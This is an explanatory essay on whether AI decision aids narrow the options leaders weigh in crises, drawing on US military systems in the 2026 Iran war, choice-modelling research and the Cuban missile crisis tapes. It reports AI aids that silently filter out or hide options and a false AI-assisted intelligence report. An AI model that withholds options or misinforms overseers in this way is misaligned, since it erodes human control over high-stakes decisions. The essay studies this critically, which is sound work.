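# Do AI Decision Aids Narrow the Options Leaders Consider in a Crisis?

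## What AI decision aids do for leaders in a crisis

An AI decision aid is software that gives a person an assessment, a list of options or a recommendation and leaves the choice to that person. Military writers usually call it an AI-enabled decision support system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support systems to the 1970s, when engineers built them largely from hand-made decision trees. Newer systems learn from data, and many now include large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), which can read reports and draft briefings.

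A crisis is a high-stakes situation that takes leaders by surprise and gives them little time to act. Existing plans may not fit a surprise, and leaders seldom have time to go back to the raw reports or have their planners start again. They mostly choose among responses that other people have worked out. Software that helps work out those responses may narrow or widen the set of options leaders consider.

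### From raw reports to a choice

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program circulated across the US military. The military began to plan a response. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false and that AI had been involved in preparing it. The example below follows a decision about a similar ship through a headquarters, with illustrative details.

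Intelligence officers first gather satellite pictures, intercepted messages, ship-tracking data and cables from embassies. *AI and expertise* (Martin), an essay the CIA published under a pen name, describes intelligence as decision-makers' delegation of their senses and sense-making to a specialist service. Leaders depended on other people to select the facts long before AI, and software now does part of the selecting. During the Iran war, US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, had hundreds of pages of State Department cables to get through. It used a tool, built by technical staff, that went through them all and summarized those likely to affect its work, such as cables about access to bases or limits on overflight (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). The tool saved the command's political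 adviser a great deal of reading, but it also sorted the cables by relevance before the adviser had seen them.

Staff then turn the reports into an assessment of what is happening or likely to happen, without advising what to do. Each section of a military staff keeps a running estimate, a judgment of its own field that it revises as news comes in. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes the running estimate as the basic unit of staff work and the natural place to begin using AI. Transportation Command already has something similar. When its commander, General Randall Reed, asks in the morning what happened, a bot gives him a summary of the previous 24 hours of aircraft movements and cargo flows in about 15 seconds. The command's chief data and AI officer told Vincent that the same summary used to take four or five people several hours.

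For the ship, the assessment would cover its cargo, its destination and the likely reaction of its owners. Planners can calculate the arrival time from speed and distance, but they have no similarly regular basis for predicting Beijing's response to a boarding party. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, advises commanders to keep these two kinds of judgment separate, because no one has accurate models of human interaction in war and some of the uncertainty will never go away. An error in the assessment also affects later planning. If planners believe the cargo is nuclear, they will prepare to seize it, and nobody will prepare in case it is machine parts.

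Next, planners draft courses of action. A course of action is a planned response specific enough for a leader to order and units to carry out, such as "board the ship on Thursday with a team from this destroyer." Other drafts might have the navy shadow the ship, diplomats ask China for an inspection, or everyone wait for better evidence. Planners must check each draft against fuel, distance, available forces and law, which is slow work and an obvious job for software. Reed said in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) that AI lets the command produce transport options earlier for US Strategic Command, which manages the nuclear arsenal, so that Strategic Command can develop its own options sooner. But when one staff builds on another's list, it may never know to ask for options that the first list omits.

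The staff cuts the drafts down to a presented list, the options the leader will see, and briefs the leader on them. Briefings are imperfect even without AI. Richards and Arrington cite an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need. Language models can write the briefing text, and some systems let officers build their own displays for comparing options.

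The leader then chooses, alone or with advisers. The options they weigh are the considered set, which may be shorter than the presented list if they dismiss some items unread, or longer if someone proposes a new one. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, confirmed in March 2026 that American forces were using advanced AI tools but said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not amount to control, because AI recommendations shorten the time available to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

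### Assessing, listing, ranking and recommending

Decision aids differ in how much of this work they take over. Wood and colleagues distinguish systems that process intelligence from those that generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. A somewhat finer division helps in thinking about the options leaders consider.

| What the aid does | Output in the case of the ship | What remains for the leader |
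|---|---|---|
| Assesses | The ship probably carries nuclear components | Find possible responses, compare them, choose |
| Lists options | Shadow, request an inspection, board or wait, in no order | Look for missing options, compare, choose |
| Ranks options | The same four, with the inspection first and boarding last | Check the order and the standard behind it, choose |
| Recommends one option | Request an inspection | Accept it, reject it or ask for alternatives |

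An aid that only assesses the situation leaves people to think of responses, although its assessment may make some responses seem more natural than others. An aid that ranks plans needs a standard, so somebody has to specify whether a good plan is one that risks few lives, uses little fuel or finishes quickly. That person may be a programmer or a junior planner whom the leader never meets. An aid that recommends a single plan also hides the lower-ranked ones from the leader.

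One system may do all four, and users can move between them within minutes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a hypothetical example in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask an aid to find targets, and it produces a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. One analyst picks a target and requests strike options, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only the forces already on station. The aid returns one revised plan, with a larger blast radius. The officers in charge must now weigh the risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. Both requests were sensible, but together they took the officers from a ranked list of targets to a single plan. Every plan the aid offered was a strike because the analyst had asked for strikes.

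### Systems in use in late 2026

The most widespread American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which brings satellite imagery, sensor data and intelligence reports into one interface. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in 2020. By 2022, 20 people in the corps were doing the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). By early 2026, every combatant command (the top-level headquarters for a region or a function such as transport) held licenses. In March, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg, 2026).

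Agent Network, launched in June 2026, comes closest to an official system for generating options. Its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a press release from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself). The department adds that the software does not select or strike targets on its own. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project. A defense intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network conceded that tracking the performance of every agent across the department is a major challenge, and Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options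 'within seconds'* (2026) concluded that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

GenAI.mil serves a much larger and more general group of users. The Department of War opened the platform in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini and announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. By then, 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform (Fortune, 2026). The department describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning, policy and logistics. The restriction to unclassified work matters in a crisis because much of the important reporting is classified. But officers who draft routine plans with a chatbot may also use one for urgent plans out of habit.

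Thunderforge is a planning tool in the stricter sense. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office in Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI in March 2025 to build it with Anduril and Microsoft. The Pacific and European commands were to receive it first, according to DefenseScoop (2025). By May 2025 the Pacific headquarters was preparing to use it for simulation and for assessing courses of action in an exercise called Pacific Sentry (Defense One, 2025). There is little evidence of how well it performs. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a claim that, in independent tests, planning teams finished their analysis of the mission 36% faster than control groups, with work at least as good. The claim appeared alongside promotion of a Scale AI e-book, and it covers speed and quality but not the number or variety of options the teams considered.

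### Targeting in Iran and the decision to attack

The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, is the first large test of these systems, and most of what the public knows about their use there concerns targeting. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and over 13,000 within 38 days. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan describes Maven as central to this effort. Anthropic's language model Claude added a layer of reasoning within Maven, she writes, and Anduril's Lattice software combined sensor data.

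Even in targeting, it is hard to establish what the software contributed to a given decision. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign say the fault was human. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

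Choosing among targets is also very different from choosing whether to attack, negotiate or wait. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems exist to generate as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. In July Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, but the war continued. A system can produce targets very efficiently without changing the list of policy options, which matters most to a president.

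How heads of government use AI when they face that second list is largely unknown. It is also unclear whether better assessments would influence their decisions. *Missing Intelligence*, from the London defense institute RUSI, argues that American intelligence was dominant in the war yet apparently had little influence on decisions in the White House. For the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal, a scholar of conflict at Tufts University, asked Claude to write a memo from the national security adviser to the president on the possible outcomes of joining Israel in an attack on Iran, using only material public by February 26. The memo, which took about four minutes, gave a rapid collapse of the Iranian government a 10–15% chance and a prolonged regional war 40–50%. It also predicted that Iran would move at once to close the Strait of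 Hormuz.

De Waal checked that the memo's sources all predated the war, but this does not quite rule out hindsight, since the model's training data may have included later events. De Waal had asked about only one course of action, and the memo assessed it at length. It closed by urging the administration to weigh alternatives the prompt had not mentioned, including covert sabotage and sanctions. De Waal does not know what advice the president actually received.

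### Two opposed expectations

Some researchers expect AI to determine what leaders see before they choose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision aids "structure the decision space before the human enters it", so a person can have formal authority over a question that software has already framed. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, add two mechanisms. One is automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. The other is the spread of shared models, which in their view reduces the differences in outlook that let people notice what the models miss.

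Commanders who use AI decision aids tend to expect more options sooner, and therefore more time to argue about them. Reed told DefenseScoop that AI gets the command to "meaningful conversations sooner", with better information. The Air Force officer in charge of a 2025 trial reported a 30-fold increase in the number of solutions, according to ExecutiveGov. This expectation and the concern that the tools narrow options could both be right in the same headquarters, if its planners receive hundreds of machine-made drafts and its commander still sees three.

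## What it means for options to narrow, and how to measure it

When planners receive hundreds of drafts and their commander sees three, whether options have narrowed depends on which set one counts. The available options are everything that could be done with the time and means at hand. The presented list is what the leader sees, and the considered set is what the leader weighs. Narrowing means a loss in the considered set, compared with the same decision made without the aid.

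Marketing researchers made similar distinctions decades ago to explain why shoppers ignore most brands. *Consideration Set Influences on Consumer Decision-Making and Choice* (Shocker, Ben-Akiva and colleagues, 1991) describes four sets, each contained in the one before: all the products anyone could buy, those a shopper knows of, those that come to mind for the purpose at hand, and the last few contenders. A leader's sets may not nest this way, since a presented list may include plans that nobody could carry out. The research the paper reviews found that most shoppers consider three to six brands. The paper also cites a 1978 analysis in which knowing the considered set accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty in what people chose, while a model of their preferences accounted for 22%. Shopping is very different from making decisions in a crisis, but these figures are a good reason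 to study what people consider before studying how they choose.

The presented list is the easiest of the three sets to study because it usually exists on paper. The considered set is harder because it is partly in people's heads. The available options are the hardest because no one can write down everything a government might do. Gettys (1983) used a workable substitute in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, a report for the US Navy. Gettys gave many people the same problem, pooled their answers and treated the pool as a lower bound on what was available. More contributors would have made the pool longer, so this method overstates the share of the available options that each person thought of.

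### Number, variety and coverage

Number is the count of distinct options in the considered set. Variety is how many different kinds of option the set contains. Coverage is whether it contains the options that informed judges rate as best. Suppose the leader facing the suspect Chinese ship weighs four boarding plans that differ only in the team and the day. The number is four, but there is only one kind of option, and if judges think an inspection request is the best response, coverage is zero. A leader who weighs one boarding plan and one inspection request has half as many options but scores higher on variety and coverage.

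Even a simple count of options can mislead, because writing the same idea several ways raises it. In *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity*, Sorensen, Ashworth and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ways researchers score sets of design ideas and found no earlier work that adjusted the count for near-duplicates. An Air Force officer reported a 30-fold increase in solutions from a 2025 trial, which could mean 30 times as many distinct ideas or 30 versions of each idea.

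Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, show how to merge duplicate ideas and measure variety. They asked 12 graduate students how their psychology department could keep attracting good students, and got 392 answers. Two people looked for duplicates independently and merged answers only when both agreed, which left 180. The researchers then arranged these as a tree, with broad approaches as limbs, major actions as branches and specific ideas as twigs. For example, "Offer a writing seminar" was a twig on the branch for improving the curriculum, which was part of the limb for educating students and faculty. Someone whose ideas fall on many limbs has thought broadly. In a military crisis, the limbs might be force, economic pressure, negotiation and waiting.

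Coverage can be poor even when someone lists many options. In Gettys's best-known problem, students suggested ways to relieve a parking shortage at the University of Oklahoma, and other people rated how useful the suggestions were. The typical student listed 11.2 actions, but only two or three of them scored above 45 on a scale where the best action scored 100. The full pool of suggestions contained 25 actions that scored that high. In a follow-up, Gettys asked participants how many good solutions they had failed to think of, and the median guess was about three, though they had missed about nine-tenths of the good options. A leader's feeling of having thought of everything is therefore weak evidence of good coverage.

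Average quality would be a poor fourth measure. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a group can raise its average by throwing weak ideas away. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, asked 141 students for solutions to three practical problems and found that those who listed more options had a better best option but a lower average. For a leader who will carry out one plan, the quality of the best option matters more than the average.

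### When cutting options is justified

Staffs discard most drafts, usually with good reason. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested software that discards options for people. They had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid and the player puts out one burning square at a time. An AI trained on the game scored every burning square, and the software let the player choose only among squares that scored within a set margin of the best. The margin ranged from zero, which left in effect one choice, to wide enough to allow any burning square. Players did best with a margin of about a tenth of the scale, when they did about 30% better than people playing unaided and about 2% better than the AI playing alone.

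By design, the aid reduced the number of options, and people made better decisions as a result. But the game had an agreed score, the number of squares saved, and the AI could practice on it. The software also showed the forbidden squares faded, so players could see which options the aid had removed. Straitouri and colleagues call it a toy game and say it may not generalize. A crisis has no agreed score or practice rounds, and the leader may never learn which options someone removed.

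Justified pruning removes options that are impossible, unlawful or clearly worse than one that remains, by standards the leader would accept. It reduces the number of options without reducing their coverage. If only the number falls, the aid may just have saved the leader some reading, but a loss of coverage is much harder to justify.

### Misweighted options and missing options

In the essay *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, describes two ways software can mislead a commander. The first is automation bias, in which the commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. The second is the triage trap, in which "options never appear at all." The system shows a single target because it has already filtered out the others, and the commander can only approve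 it or not.

Talbert's example of misweighting comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot missile crews had human observations that conflicted with automated threat classifications but trusted the classifications. This contributed to losses that included two friendly aircraft. For evidence of missing options, Talbert relies mainly on contested press reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, and on logical argument. The essay identifies a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

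The distinction matters for remedies because training people to distrust a recommendation may help them weigh the options on the screen, but it does not reveal which options are missing. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require that systems show competing hypotheses and alternatives.

Psychology separates the terms less cleanly. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers both following bad advice and overlooking a problem that the machine failed to flag. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured the second kind of error. When prescribing software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no software. Correct alerts cut errors by 58.8%. So people do search less when they expect a machine to search for them. But missing an error in a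 prescription is different from failing to think of a blockade, and the size of the effect may not carry over.

### A model of limited attention

A leader can also choose badly while weighing every visible option perfectly. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model a person who has a fixed ranking of the options but notices each one only with some probability. The person then picks the highest-ranked option among those noticed. If nothing comes to mind, the person falls back on a default, such as leaving a shop without buying. To choose option *a*, the person must notice *a* and miss everything ranked above it. Writing γ(*a*) for the probability of noticing *a*, this gives:

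P(*a*) = γ(*a*) × the product of (1 − γ(*b*)) for every option *b* ranked above *a*

In a hypothetical case, a leader prefers a blockade to an air strike, and an air strike to diplomacy. Without an aid, the leader notices each option independently with probability 0.5 and chooses the preferred one among those noticed. The chance of choosing the blockade is therefore 50%, and the chance of choosing the strike is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If an aid lists only the strike and diplomacy, the leader becomes very likely to notice those two. The leader also becomes less likely to think of a blockade, because considering the list takes up the available time.

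| Option, best first | Noticed without aid | Chosen without aid | Noticed with aid | Chosen with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 0.5 | 50% | 0.2 | 20% |
| Air strike | 0.5 | 25% | 0.95 | 76% |
| Diplomacy | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.95 | 3.8% |
| Default (nothing noticed) | | 12.5% | | 0.2% |

The leader's preferences are the same in both cases, yet the strike is now three times as likely. The expected number of options noticed has also risen, from 1.5 to 2.1. But if informed judges agree with the leader that the blockade is best, the chance that the leader considers the best option has dropped from 50% to 20%. Researchers who only counted options would conclude that the aid had widened the leader's choice.

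The aid does help in one respect, by almost always leaving the leader at least one option. Whether this makes up for losing the best option, the blockade, depends on how much better it is than the next best. Suppose the blockade is worth 100 to the leader, the default is worth nothing and diplomacy is worth half as much as the strike. The aid then leaves the leader better off on average if the strike is worth more than about 64.

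The example also shows why researchers cannot detect narrowing from choices alone. A second leader might rank the strike first, the blockade second and diplomacy third, and notice them with probabilities of 0.76, 0.83 and 0.95. This leader would choose each option as often as the aided leader in the table. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell whether a leader had forgotten the blockade or had considered it and preferred the strike.

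In the working-paper version, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) show that the two cases can in principle be separated by removing the blockade and seeing how often each leader then chooses the strike. For the leader who prefers the blockade, the strike's share rises from 76% to 95%, because nothing better can displace it. For the leader who prefers the strike, it stays at 76%. But nobody can rerun a crisis often enough to measure this, and the method assumes that the chance of noticing an option does not depend on what else is on offer. Manzini and Mariotti cite evidence that this roughly holds for brands, but they also prove that without this assumption, practically any pattern of choices fits any ranking. Lists of military options may well violate it. A plan to inspect ships could remind a leader of a blockade, while ten detailed strike plans could keep the leader from noticing it.

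Researchers therefore have to record what people consider as well as what they choose. Two experiments in Nedungadi's *Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets* (1990) made some brands easier to remember and measured recall, consideration, choice and evaluation separately. According to Shocker and colleagues, the prompts changed which brands people chose without changing how they rated them. By contrast, an AI assessment that persuades a leader that a blockade would fail changes how the leader rates that option. The leader may be wrong to reject the blockade, but has still considered it.

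### The argument in five premises

The claim that AI decision aids narrow leaders' options, to their cost, depends on five premises:

1. Leaders in a crisis choose mostly from lists that other people or machines have prepared.
2. People seldom supply what a list lacks.
3. Recommendations and wording draw attention away from the other options.
4. AI-written lists omit options that a human staff would have included.
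5. The resulting loss makes decisions worse.

An incomplete list reduces coverage only if it also stops people from thinking for themselves, or if they were already relying on a list. In the model, suppose the list omits the blockade but the leader is as likely to think of it as before, with probability 0.5. The leader still chooses it half the time, and the aid mainly replaces inaction and diplomacy with air strikes.

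Even when an aid lists every option, leaders may consider only some of them. An aid could show all three options but recommend the strike so firmly that nobody discusses the blockade. The considered set would then lack full coverage even though the presented list had it.

The premise about AI-written lists depends on a comparison with lists written by human staffs, which also omit options. A leader whose staff would have left out the blockade loses nothing when the AI's list leaves it out too. If AI lists include good options that staffs usually miss, the argument favors using the aids, because people's failure to fill gaps makes a fuller list more valuable. In the example, if the blockade were on the aid's list and had a 0.95 chance of being noticed, the leader would choose it 95% of the time.

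### What a fair test would look like

According to *Cognitive and Affective Aspects of Creative Option Generation in Everyday Life Situations*, experiments on decisions have typically asked people to choose from a fixed list of options. Such studies can show which options people favor, but not whether the list kept a good option out of the discussion. A fair test would let participants add their own options.

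An experiment to measure narrowing would give many teams of people who handle crises the same crisis, reports and deadline, and randomly assign them to work with or without an AI aid. Some of the teams without the aid should receive a list of options written by human planners, because leaders without AI usually have a staff. If no team without AI had a list, researchers could not tell the effect of AI from the effect of having any list.

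Researchers would save each list of options presented, record the discussion, and decide beforehand what counts as considering an option, such as someone giving a reason for or against it. Private questionnaires can catch options that people weighed but never mentioned, but every team needs the same questions. Nordfält, Hjalmarsson and colleagues (2004), in *Measuring Consideration Sets through Recall or Recognition*, compared two common methods in 670 households and found that people report considering more brands when they pick the ones they recognize than when they have to recall them. If the aided teams ticked options on a screen while the others wrote from memory, the aid would appear to widen choice even if it had no effect.

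Next, researchers would pool the options from all the teams, add any from outside experts, merge the duplicates and sort the rest into a tree. Judges would rate them without knowing which came from teams with the aid. Someone would first have to rewrite every option in the same plain style, since a chatbot's phrasing is often easy to spot. Participants should not serve as judges, although they did in the graduate-student study by Engelmann and Gettys. At least two judges should rate the same sample independently so that readers can see how far they agree. Del Missier and colleagues found that their two raters agreed closely on what kind of option each answer was, but rather less closely on how good it was. Judgments of quality would probably diverge further in a crisis, where experts may disagree about whether force would work at all. Researchers should then report coverage separately for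 each school of thought instead of averaging across them.

After the teams have chosen, researchers would show them the highly rated options they had missed. If a team says it would have switched to one of them, it had lost an option it wanted. A team that chose a strike and still prefers it after seeing the blockade option may have lost little, although people also tend to defend a choice they have just made.

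The test would need about 40 teams in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in coverage from 50% to 20% of teams, the drop in the invented example. It would need nearly 400 in each condition to detect a fall from 50% to 40%. Researchers can use a war game with a handful of teams to see how an option disappears from a discussion, but not to estimate how often that happens.

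## The options Kennedy's advisers considered in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is better than a war game for studying how options disappear from a discussion, because President Kennedy secretly taped many of his advisers' meetings. On October 14, 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of October 16 and called together the advisers who became known as ExComm. On October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. No AI helped write the assessments or the options, so the recordings offer a baseline for how people narrow and widen the options they consider on their own.

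### The first day

Secretary of State Dean Rusk opened the discussion of options with two broad courses, according to the John F. Kennedy Library transcript of the first meeting. The United States could launch a sudden air strike, with or without an invasion, or it could build up pressure in public while preparing for war. Under the second course, the Organization of American States would demand an inspection, the Canadian ambassador would privately warn Fidel Castro that Moscow was using him, and American allies would stop their flights and shipping to Cuba. Rusk mentioned a blockade only to say that this plan would not include one for the moment.

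The discussion turned to the size of the strike. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said that it would have to come before the missiles were ready to fire and hit airfields and possible nuclear storage sites too. He said it would kill perhaps two or three thousand Cubans. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted a naval blockade alongside the strike to keep out replacements. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, questioned whether the strike had to be so large. Kennedy listed a strike on the missiles, a wider strike, and a wider strike with a blockade, and his brother Robert, the attorney general, added invasion.

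By the end of the meeting, the options Kennedy was considering had narrowed to three kinds of attack: the small strike, the general strike and invasion. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said. Bundy asked whether Kennedy had definitely decided against a political track, and someone, probably Taylor, replied that they would develop both.

McNamara and his deputy spent the last 40 minutes before the evening meeting outlining three courses of action. Naftali and Zelikow give the transcript in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The first course was political, with approaches to Castro, Khrushchev and the allies, and McNamara expected it to fail. Under the second, which the group had not yet discussed, the United States would watch Cuba openly and indefinitely, use a blockade to keep out further offensive weapons, and threaten to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba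 made any offensive move. The third was military action of any size. This was apparently the first time anyone had offered Kennedy a blockade as an alternative to a strike.

Kennedy did not pursue it. He also saw little promise in a plan from Rusk's State Department to give Castro 24 hours to turn against the Soviets, which Rusk himself thought had perhaps one chance in a hundred of working. Kennedy then numbered his options again, from a strike on the missiles up to invasion, and asked the vice president to choose between the first two.

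McNamara admitted that nobody had drawn up a specific plan for the smallest strike, which would hit only the missiles and the nuclear storage sites. He said the Pentagon ought to provide one because Kennedy had shown interest. The Joint Chiefs preferred no military action at all to such a limited strike. A leader who had asked only for the staff's best plan would probably not have received this option.

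The recorder was still running after Kennedy left the room, and McNamara returned to the idea of a blockade. He had come to believe that the missiles did not change the strategic balance. He saw the problem as mainly one of domestic politics, because Kennedy had publicly promised to act if offensive weapons appeared in Cuba. So he had looked for a way to keep that promise without an attack, and had arrived at searching every ship. He conceded that this option did not seem very acceptable, but told his colleagues to "wait until you work on the others."

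The blockade became an option because McNamara had changed the question. Even a long list of ways to destroy the missiles could have omitted it. Bundy instead tried to add to the list by thinking of something the Chiefs would not normally consider. He suggested dropping a battalion of paratroopers to seize the missiles after an air strike, but soon agreed that it was probably a bad idea. McNamara called it a small variant of a plan they already had.

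### From five plans to a blockade

Kennedy spent much of October 17 on a campaign trip to Connecticut while his advisers met without him. When he rejoined them on the morning of October 18, new photographs showed what looked like sites for missiles with twice the range of those already found. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) contains a transcript of the discussion that followed.

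McNamara presented plans numbered I to V. Plan I called for about 50 sorties, or single flights by one aircraft, against the known medium-range missiles. Plan II used about 100 and added aircraft on the ground as targets, Plan III used about 200, and Plan V was an invasion. McNamara and Taylor argued that the new targets merged Plan II into Plan III, and McNamara advised against considering any military action short of invasion. Kennedy asked whether the choice was really between III and V, and McNamara said yes. The plans differed a good deal in scale but had little variety by the measures in the previous section.

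A few minutes later Bundy asked Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, which option he preferred. Thompson chose the blockade, with a demand that the Soviets dismantle the missiles already in Cuba. Robert Kennedy asked him to explain it because "he hasn't heard the explanation of the blockade," apparently meaning the president. McNamara's deputy pointed out that the president already had a paper on it in front of him. McNamara had also outlined the idea to the president two evenings before. The blockade was already among the options presented, but it was only properly discussed once someone whose judgment of the Soviets carried weight supported it.

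Objections to a blockade came quickly. Kennedy asked what it would do about the missiles already in place. Robert Kennedy called it a very slow death, with months of searching ships and public argument. Others expected Khrushchev to blockade West Berlin in return. The paper also assumed that the United States would declare war on Cuba, which raised a legal problem. Thompson thought a declaration would make the Soviets more likely to respect the blockade.

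Kennedy then changed the plan because he saw little sense in declaring war without invading. He proposed to send Khrushchev a message, start the blockade without declaring war, and destroy the missiles if work on them continued. George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that such a blockade would be illegal, and Rusk suggested relying on the Rio Treaty, the defense pact of the Americas. Kennedy's version was close to what the government eventually did, but it was not on the list in that form and emerged only from an argument about a flawed option.

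The next morning, the Joint Chiefs tried to talk Kennedy out of a blockade. Air Force chief Curtis LeMay told him it would lead straight to war and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich" (transcript by Naftali, Zelikow and May, 2001, *Meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the Cuban Missile Crisis*). The other advisers met separately that day, again without the president.

Kennedy's advisers disagreed, and by the afternoon of October 20 the formal choice had narrowed to a blockade or an air strike. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record a written plan for each. The "blockade route" came with a draft speech by Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's counsel, and the "air strike route" was also known as the Bundy plan.

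In discussion, the advisers proposed at least four plans under the papers' two headings. McNamara wanted a blockade followed by negotiation, in which the United States would have to offer something. John McCone, the director of the CIA, wanted a blockade with a threat to bomb the missiles if the Soviets did not dismantle them within 72 hours. Robert Kennedy preferred to start with the blockade, wait briefly, and bomb if construction went on. Taylor wanted to bomb at once, before the Soviets could hide the missiles. Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered preparations for a strike on the missiles alone within three days, although McNamara warned that a strike would destroy two-thirds of them at best. The Air Force put its chance of hitting the known targets at 90 percent.

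In a television interview that December, Kennedy said the group would probably have chosen less prudently if it had had to act in the first 24 hours. He was judging his own decision after it had succeeded, but the tapes support his main point, since on the first day he had expected to bomb. During the extra days, the photographs of October 18 led McNamara and Taylor to argue for a larger attack. But the delay also gave Thompson time to make the case for a blockade, and intelligence analysts time to estimate that the Soviets would not use force to push their ships through one.

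### How the options compare with Allison's six

*Essence of Decision* (1971), the best-known analysis of the crisis, by the political scientist Graham Allison, sorts the options into six categories. The records show when each came up and what became of it.

| Option | Who raised it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Bundy, on the first evening, as a case to examine | Rusk argued against it on October 18; neither plan of October 20 included it |
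| Diplomatic pressure | Rusk, at the first meeting | Became part of the blockade plan |
| Secret approach to Castro | Rusk, at the first meeting | Kennedy saw little in it; a draft message circulated briefly on October 20 |
| Invasion | Rusk, at the first meeting | Preparations continued as a later step |
| Air strike | Rusk, at the first meeting | Kennedy's expected choice on October 16; the rival plan on October 20 |
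| Blockade | Taylor, at the first meeting, as part of a strike; McNamara, that evening, as an alternative | Kennedy chose it on October 20 |

All six options had come up by the end of the first day. A researcher who counted the options mentioned by then would find almost none missing, even though Kennedy himself was weighing only attacks. The later meetings mostly changed how seriously he took options he had already heard.

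Kennedy's advisers developed the option of doing nothing the least. When they met on October 22, hours before he announced the blockade on television, they had a first reaction from Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister. Rusk found it comforting that Macmillan "had not thought of anything we hadn't thought of," according to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). Kennedy said the message contained the best argument for taking no action, and that he now needed strong arguments for acting. An outsider's view is useful for checking whether a group has missed an option, but Macmillan's arrived after Kennedy had decided.

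### The missiles in Turkey

Allison's list does not include the missile trade that helped end the crisis as a separate option. The United States had about fifteen Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, well within range of the Soviet Union. On the first evening they came up only as a comparison, when Kennedy said that the Soviet move was as if the United States had suddenly put missiles in Turkey, which would be dangerous. Bundy reminded him that the United States had done so.

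On October 18, Kennedy himself suggested that if Khrushchev began to pull his missiles out of Cuba, the United States could take its Jupiter missiles out of Turkey. He later called this the only offer that would make sense. Bundy replied that the United States could make the same offer alongside a sudden air strike. Rusk warned that openly trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey would be quite serious, although the government had already talked with the Turks about removing the Jupiters for other reasons. The discussion then moved on to Berlin.

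On October 20 a missile trade had more support. McNamara said that the United States would have to be prepared to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to offer the missiles in Turkey at once, along with the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Kennedy sharply refused to give up the base, but he was willing to discuss the missiles later, preferably if the Soviets asked first. The trade was dropped as an immediate option because of its timing, since few people in the room disputed that it might become necessary.

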